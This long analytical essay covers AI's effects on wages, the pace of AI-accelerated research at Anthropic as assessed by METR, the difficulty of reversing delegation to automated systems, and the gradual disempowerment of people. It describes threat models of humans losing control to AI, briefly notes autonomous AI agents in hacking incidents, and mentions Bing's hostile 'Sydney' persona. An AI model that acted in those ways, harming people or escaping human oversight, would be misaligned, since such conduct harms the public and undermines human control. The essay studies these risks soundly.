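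Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" (2025) is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labour's place in the economy. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises the model, AI eventually automates every "bottleneck" task, without which growth would stall. Until then, labour and computing power multiply each other, so growth requires both. Afterwards they add together, and more computing power is enough for growth. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skill, much like the 0.2 machine-hours in the cooking example. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

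Those two results can both be true. Suppose people do 100 hours of cooking and earn the equivalent of 0.2 machine-hours for each, or 20 in total. If the economy also has 100 machine-hours, total income is 120 machine-hours and people receive about 17 per cent of it. If it has 10,000 machine-hours, people still receive 20, but their share falls to about 0.2 per cent.

Restrepo's lower limit on wages is harder to reconcile with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. The two results probably differ because of what workers need besides their own labour. People who could withdraw and run the old economy among themselves would never have to accept less than they used to earn. But the old economy used land, buildings and power stations, and if the owners can earn more by using these for data centres, the workers will not regain the use of them.

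Labour could also keep a fixed share of income if machines never master some essential physical task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out this case. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is easier to make machines reason than to make them perceive and move like a small child. In the model, output is *Y* = *A* × *C*^(1−β) × *P*^β, where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work, *A* is the level of technology and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much physical work matters. AI does the cognitive work, people do the physical work, and under perfect competition wages make up a share β of all income, however large *C* becomes. If β is 0.3 and AI multiplies cognitive work by 1,000, output and wages both rise about 126-fold.

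This is an attractive future for anyone who works with their hands, but it depends on some task remaining impossible for machines at any price. A robot that could do the task, even at enormous expense, would cap wages again, and the cap would fall as computing power became cheaper.

### Work and income that might remain

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* replies to Restrepo that the economy will still need human work, because somebody has to check what the machines produce. On this view, growth depends less on the cost of automating a task than on the cost of having people verify the result. If an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts a day but a law firm's staff can properly check only 20, the firm can safely sign only 20, and a second drafting system would not raise that number. The paper predicts that human work will move towards setting goals for machines, verifying their output, accepting liability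 for it and giving it meaning.

However, AI systems can also do the checking. They can test software and compare the clauses of a contract, and once they check contracts more reliably than a lawyer, her check adds cost without adding safety. Liability may remain a reason to employ her for longer, since a client can sue a lawyer and a court can bar her from practising. But one lawyer can accept liability for thousands of contracts she has not read, like the minister who signs four hundred machine-drafted decisions a day, so requiring a human to be liable might preserve the job for very few people.

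Customers want some services only if a person provides them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still watch human tournaments, and most mourners would probably not want a robot to lead a funeral. A machine can therefore match a human performer's every word and movement and still fail to supply what the customer wants. Demand for such services could support a large part of the population only if customers can afford them, and people who have lost their wages cannot pay much.

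People can also live on income from property, as landlords and the narrator of *Manna* do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, so anyone with savings can buy a claim on its profits. This helps people who have only their wages the least. Korinek proposes that governments take a small share of the rapidly growing output and give it to workers whose labour has lost value. If output grew tenfold, 5 per cent of it would equal half of the economy's earlier output. Such a transfer would be easy to afford, but people who had lost the influence their work gave them might not be able to insist on it.

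### The case that change will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will stay in charge of it. They published the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything without becoming agents.

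They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they and colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions of their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, although far more powerful methods existed.

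Caution of this kind is often justified. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators slow adoption further. After the "flash crash" of share prices in 2010, which automated trading was thought to have contributed to, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast.

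People are slow to change their habits even where little can go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factory owners similarly gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big improvements came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

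Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems far more advanced than those of 2025, but still think that controlling them will make up a growing part of people's jobs. A hospital that cannot check its AI risks lawsuits and patient deaths, so it has its own reasons to keep people in control. If this is right, the redundancy assumption fails because, although the AI itself may be very cheap, making it safe enough to use without people is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, but attach no probabilities to it and do not try to describe what comes afterwards.

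### Jobs, firms and code

Labour-market data up to 2025 mostly fit this account. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. By the end of 2024 most of the workers' employers encouraged chatbot use, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 1 per cent. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025.

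Young workers are the exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied the payroll records of millions of Americans in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025). After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology might explain part of this, although the researchers tried to rule these causes out by comparing workers within the same firm. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners, which does not yet amount to redundancy. All these figures predate the models of 2026.

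By 2026, programming had changed more than most work. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, which tests AI models, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. But he calculates, using several standard economic models, that AI coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done in every case.

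The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for code written by machines, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Writing more code also may not produce more finished software. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, check whether it works and persuade people to use it, so a company that writes code eight times as fast may just have more work waiting at each of these steps.

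### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes a whole profession redundant, AI research is a likely first candidate. Much of the work happens on computers, success is often measurable, and the people who do it know the tools best. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, published the most thorough outside study so far on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, four of its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and productivity, and interviewed about 15 employees.

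They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

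This is a higher figure than Anthropic had given. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that statement was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

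Anthropic's later publications put the speed-up at at least 1.5 in September and then at about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher than 1.7 because it includes models that the company had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI now, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This does not mean that AI does 80 per cent of the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and contributes little entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

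Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be. She works at METR but had no part in the study. AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If both used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

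Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, which brings her very uncertain estimate of the labour needed to about ten times. At ten times the labour, each researcher would experience ten working days for every day in the outside world.

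In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a similar answer, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. An experiment that METR published in 2025 also gives reason to doubt such estimates. The 16 experienced programmers in it took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved much since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

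The finding that progress has doubled is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) adds that the acceleration may exist only for tasks a computer can grade, not for "messy" ones. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is.

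Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies but depends on them for access, and critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic. In this case, the dependence would, if anything, tempt METR to understate the speed-up, because its conclusion was less comfortable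 for Anthropic than the company's own public statement.

Everything in the report is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The report measures how fast a company invents new models. They claimed that hospitals, banks and ministries would take decades to reorganise around such inventions, not that invention itself would be slow. They also predicted something close to the report's finding that AI mostly assists researchers who remain in charge.

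Anthropic's own adoption of AI is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that most of the 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Fourteen months later, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in the company's progress. The constraints that slow adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's account hardly applied. No regulator has to approve an AI system before a laboratory uses it to build the next one, although a mistake there could do more harm than a mistake in a hospital's sepsis alarm. Autonomous AI agents were also involved in several serious hacking incidents in 2026, which makes it harder to assume that companies will keep control of AI because it is in their interest.

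METR found no bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion. For now, researchers are part of the remaining bottleneck, and one who gets ten times as much done is worth more to her employer as long as AI cannot do the work without her. If it learns to, her wage will depend on what it costs to run the AI in her place.

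## Whether people could take back decisions they have delegated

An employer who replaces a researcher with AI may later want her back. A month after she leaves, a call and a higher salary might be enough to rehire her. Ten years later, she has retired, nobody has trained a successor, and the company has reorganised itself around work that no person could do as fast. The employer still has the right to reverse the decision, but may no longer be able to afford it.

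### The cost of reversal

Dependence on an AI system is easiest to measure by what people would lose if they made the decisions themselves again or handed them to somebody else. The losses include money, time, harm during the changeover, and whatever the system did better than its replacement. By this measure no delegation is strictly irreversible, but it becomes irreversible in practice when nobody in charge will accept the losses. What they will accept depends partly on how bad the system's decisions are. A city would accept a week of chaos to get rid of software that sends ambulances to the wrong address, but not to get rid of software that makes the buses slightly late.

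Taking back delegated decisions can be difficult for several reasons. People lose skills when they stop practising them, or retire without teaching anyone. An organisation can also lose staff and records. Even if plenty of people can still assess a tax return, a tax office may have no desks for them and no case files that a human can read. Some systems are too fast or too complex to follow, so people can switch them off but cannot do their work. Rivals may also gain when an organisation stops using AI. A shipping company that gives it up will lose customers to one that keeps it, even if its staff have kept their skills. A law that made every shipping company give up AI would remove that disadvantage but would not restore lost skills.

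People also lose more by taking back a decision that AI makes well. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook 2025) cites an insurance study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If that held everywhere, a country that went back to human driving would have about twelve times as many injury claims, even if its drivers had kept up their skills.

### How sensible delegations add up

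*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" in which people lose authority to AI without anyone deciding to give it up. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) Firms that let AI guide their decisions outcompete those that don't, so the rest adopt it too. Business then moves too fast for managers to supervise the systems, and replacing the managers with AI starts to look inevitable. Soon only AI can keep pace with other firms' AI, and its work expands from writing emails to running departments and supply chains. By then people's livelihoods depend on the systems, and nobody has the skills to take over from them. Governments accept the same dependence in their armies, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

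Suppose a supermarket chain lets AI recommend how much to order. Its 40 buyers check the recommendations and could go back to ordering from spreadsheets tomorrow. After a good year, the chain lets the software place the orders and keeps five buyers to deal with complaints. Its suppliers adopt AI as well, and prices begin to change every few minutes. Because the forecasts are accurate, the chain sells half its warehouses and holds two days of stock instead of ten. To return to human ordering, it would now have to hire buyers, acquire warehouses and persuade its suppliers to keep prices fixed long enough for people to read them.

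Each of these steps can pass an honest cost-benefit test. If each saves €2 million a year and adds €5 million to the price of going back, a manager who never expects to go back will count only the savings. After six such steps, reversing them all would cost €30 million at once and €12 million a year in lost savings, although nobody at the company approved a €30 million commitment.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as a mechanism, without data or probabilities, and their comparison with the power grid shows that people can depend on a system and still control it. They are right that no country could shut off its grid without immense harm, but governments still regulate the price of electricity, close coal plants and decide who may own the network. Similarly, the supermarket might never return to human buyers, but it could still order its software to favour local farms and check whether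 it did. It loses control only when nobody can tell whether the software followed the order, or when no other person or system could do the job differently. A second supplier of AI would help, unless both products make the same mistakes.

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks people would lose control even to AI that acted in their best interests. He assumes that AI becomes better than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people delegate more and more until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse. Institutions then begin to resist human decisions. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a surgeon who overrules the AI. Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, but the rest of his argument does not depend on this judgement about whether the outcome is bad.

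Krook's model is conservatorship, in which an American court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 while recording albums and touring the world. Her case shows that being capable is not enough to regain control, because a person under guardianship has to convince somebody else of it. But her conservatorship ended because a judge had authority over the guardian. Krook's analogy would support permanent loss of control only if people had kept no such authority over AI.

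Krook calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable" in his abstract, but in the paper itself he argues only that people may need a long time to relearn what they have lost. His main recent evidence is a survey of 319 office workers, who reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI they were using. People who think less about a task may still be able to think about it, so the survey cannot show how hard relearning would be.

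### The operator who waits for a breakdown

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. But they leave those operators the tasks they cannot automate, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

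Operators are badly placed to monitor an automated process or to take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the machine usually fails when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator has to be better than average at a job she hardly ever does. She also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who steps in during an emergency has to act before she understands what is going on.

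On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, the crew never recognised what had happened, and the plane fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

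Bainbridge also noticed that such systems can seem safer than they are for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, while their successors have only watched it run. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending could offset some of the money saved on operators through automation.

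### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

Researchers have begun to measure these effects in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but as part of a larger trial they used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

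In earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If both results hold, a hospital that switches off its AI loses that gain, and its doctors perform worse, at least for a while, than they did before they had it.

But the Polish doctors may have done worse for other reasons. They were not randomly assigned to work with AI, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against blaming AI alone. A heavier workload is another possible cause, since the doctors carried out 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, that they found per examination hardly changed.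 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial later looked for the effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. For experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

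Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may disappear once doctors have to work entirely without AI. If so, the delegation is easy to reverse in this case, but the evidence for that is weak. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it, and the beginners were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill. The result for the experienced group is also compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

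Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 per cent of the marks (Shen and Tamkin put it at 17), and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when supervising a machine that writes it. Programmers without AI had run into three errors each on average, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves.

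How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Four participants had it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more interested or more able. The experiment also covered only about an hour of learning and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which leave the programmer less to do, to have a larger effect, but they did not test any.

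Other research on students suggests a similar effect but does not measure its size. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming courses. About two-thirds of the studies reported that students relied too much on the agents and learned superficially.

How hard it is to take back a delegated decision depends a good deal on whether people have forgotten the necessary skill or never had it. People generally relearn something faster than they first learned it, and the Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience. A profession whose beginners never learn the work loses its ability gradually as older members retire, and tests of the current staff will not reveal the loss. If firms also hire fewer beginners, as American payroll data suggest they have in the occupations most exposed to AI, the shortage will appear only when those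 firms look for senior people. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" begins long after people have lost such skills. None of the experiments covers close to a generation.

### Two systems that governments did stop

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had correctly reported no income while out of work, the government would tell her she owed money, and she would have to prove otherwise with payslips that were often years old.

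Officials had used averaging before, but they had checked the results by hand and contacted employers. Without those checks, the department went from challenging about 20,000 people a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. In November 2019, when it was about to lose a case brought by Deanna Amato, it stopped claiming debts based on averaging alone, and it later repaid the money. A royal commission heard from families who blamed the scheme for suicides.

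The Dutch tax authority caused similar harm with its childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and people without Dutch nationality received higher scores, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials examined the high-scoring applications but could not see the reason for a score. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or underpaying their own contribution, had to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model helped select whom to investigate, but much of the harm came from the full repayments, which officials and judges had decided to require even for small mistakes.

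In both countries, people who were in a position to notice the problem did so years before it ended.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department | They advised that debts based on averaging had no basis in law. The cabinet approved the scheme the next year on the understanding that the law need not change. |
| Australia, 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal for welfare appeals | He ruled such debts unlawful. The department did not appeal, which kept the question away from the higher courts, and continued. |
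| Australia, 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The office criticised how the scheme treated people but gave no ruling on whether it was legal. |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority | She advised her superiors to compensate a group of parents. They set her memo aside. |
| Netherlands, 2017 | National Ombudsman | He recommended compensation for 232 families, who did not get it for years. |
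| Netherlands, until October 2019 | Council of State, the highest court for such cases | It upheld full repayment for years before it changed its interpretation of the law. |

A society can go on suffering from a system that it could easily abandon. Ministers and senior officials could have ended either scheme at almost any time. The calculations were simple, payslips and tax records still existed, and no rival country would have gained. These officials kept the schemes going because they had promised savings or a hard line on fraud. The victims and their lawyers wanted to stop the schemes but lacked the power.

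Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are evidence against the idea that automated decisions tend to become permanent. Courts, journalists, members of parliament and ombudsmen kept enough independence, and enough understanding of the rules, to force a change. But their task was easier than it would be with a complex AI system. Carney could see what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging by doing the sum himself, which he could not have done with a model that weighs thousands of factors. The Dutch officials who received scores without reasons had already lost some of their ability to check decisions. Scandals are also a biased sample, because we know about these two only because somebody noticed the errors and won the challenge, and we would not hear about a system whose errors nobody could detect.

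Stopping a system does not undo what it did, either. Australia could recalculate and refund the debts, but it could not reverse the deaths. In the Netherlands, compensating families has taken years longer than deciding to change course, because caseworkers have to reconstruct what happened to each family, partly from the authority's badly kept files. More than a thousand children from affected families had gone into care, and nobody can say how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

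### Keeping in practice

Some organisations have people practise the tasks they have delegated to machines so that they can more easily take them back. Airline pilots use autopilots for most of a flight, but they regularly practise engine failures, stalls and landings by hand in simulators. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration also asked airlines to let pilots fly manually more often on ordinary flights. Bainbridge had already recommended that factory operators take manual control for a short part of every shift. She warned, though, that simulators prepare people only for failures that somebody has thought of.

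In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. Most could still handle the controls well, even those who rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a small study of one profession, but it is discouraging for government, where nearly all the work consists of thinking tasks.

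People have also gone back to older methods after giving them up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and reintroduced it in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam satellite signals. Merchant officers had continued to learn it, so there were still enough people who could teach it. In the Netherlands, nearly everyone voted by machine until 2006, when campaigners showed on television that they could alter the results. Within about three years, the whole country was using paper ballots again. Results came in later on election night, but counting ballots required no special skill, and no other country gained an advantage by keeping its machines.

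Simulator training costs airlines money and brings in no revenue. They keep paying for it largely because regulators require it of every airline, so none can undercut the others by dropping it. A benefits office could do something similar by having its staff decide a few hundred cases a year without software and comparing their decisions with the software's, which would also expose mistakes like Robodebt's. Such practice can preserve only skills that people already have. If AI systems come to run a market that no human trader could ever follow, people would have to simplify the market before they could take it back.

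## Whether institutions would still serve people they do not need

When a benefits office has staff decide a few hundred cases a year by hand, it pays for a safeguard that mostly helps claimants. It will do this only if someone in government thinks the claimants are worth the expense. Ministers have both decent and selfish reasons to think so. The selfish ones are that claimants vote, have relatives who pay taxes, and often go back to work themselves. According to the lost-leverage assumption, institutions treat people well largely for such selfish reasons and would stop once AI did the work.

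### How people could lose influence without a struggle

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems, and call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, partly because those institutions need people.

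People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because others need them. A customer in a rich country can buy coffee nearly anywhere because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much this dependence protects us, because no society has ever been without it.

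In these scenarios, AI removes institutions' need for people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an erosion of control in which companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind their rivals. Training an engineer takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions when they employ people, but not when they use software. Once people expect machines to take over a trade, they stop learning it, which gives employers another reason to buy the machines. Governments may also prefer officials who cannot take bribes or plot a coup. The argument relies on the redundancy assumption, so it fails to the extent that people keep work that machines cannot do.

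People also lose the influence they had through strikes, purchases and votes. An employer loses nothing when people he doesn't need go on strike, and people without wages can't use their spending to reward companies that make what they want. Elections may continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and voters can't understand the answers. Where institutions already profit from harming people, as tobacco companies did, AI helps them do it more efficiently.

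Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it used to die out with its believers, but one that AI systems write, spread and read would not face that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it suggests that a cultural pattern can survive because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it is useful to people.

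Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. The companies can spend their profits lobbying against both policies.

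Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another healthy instead, since all three start out in reasonable shape. He is right that feedback alone does not determine whether they improve or decline. Something has to start the decline, and in Kulveit's paper this is mainly the loss of wages. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a change in culture could also start it, if people came to believe that giving AI as much power as possible as quickly as possible is good.

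Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss would be effectively permanent, because people would have lost their usual means of correcting institutions. This part of the argument is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. Lost wages and weaker votes could take away their influence. Whether they could restore it depends on how hard it is to take back delegated decisions, on which the evidence is mixed, and on whether people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance.

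### Poorer, or only less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich or grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is thriving.

Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100 to 5 per cent. They are then five times as rich as before, and most of them might not complain. But if demand from machines has meanwhile raised the price of land and energy tenfold, people who spend the same fraction of their income on these can buy only half as much as before, and could be short of food even if they had unlimited entertainment.

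Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose peoples remain marginal in the states around them. They add that under absolute disempowerment, markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because serving machines would be more profitable.

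David Duvenaud, a co-author and a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, expects relative disempowerment to come first and to be pleasant. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he described a long period of luxury apartments and cheap services. He said the frightening phase would begin once the machine economy had doubled so many times that some basic resource ran short. A family living on an acre might then look selfish to a government that could use the same land and sunlight to run millions of digital minds.

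Kulveit and colleagues think even relative disempowerment would waste an enormous part of humanity's potential. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live could reasonably disagree. Absolute disempowerment is bad on almost any view, but more has to go wrong for it to happen. Feeding everybody would take a tiny share of an economy a hundred times the size of today's, so a small tax or a few generous owners could prevent absolute disempowerment.

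### When it pays to cut services

A made-up budget shows how a government's incentives could change. A state has revenue of 100 and can save 10 by cutting schools and clinics. The cuts leave workers less healthy and less educated, so they produce 20 per cent less, and the state loses 20 per cent of the revenue that depends on them.

| Revenue that depends on workers | Revenue lost through the cut | Gain from the cut | Electoral penalty that would prevent it |
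|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | −6 | None needed |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | Any |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | More than 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | More than 10 |

If 80 units of revenue depend on workers, closing the clinics costs the state 6, and even a government that despises its citizens will keep them open. If only 10 units do, closing them gains the state 8. The government may still refuse, because it cares about people or wants to win the next election. It will keep the clinics open if the electoral penalty, meaning the value it places on the votes it would lose, is above 8. The argument that a state would stop serving people it does not need therefore has to assume that their votes lose influence, as well as that their work loses value.

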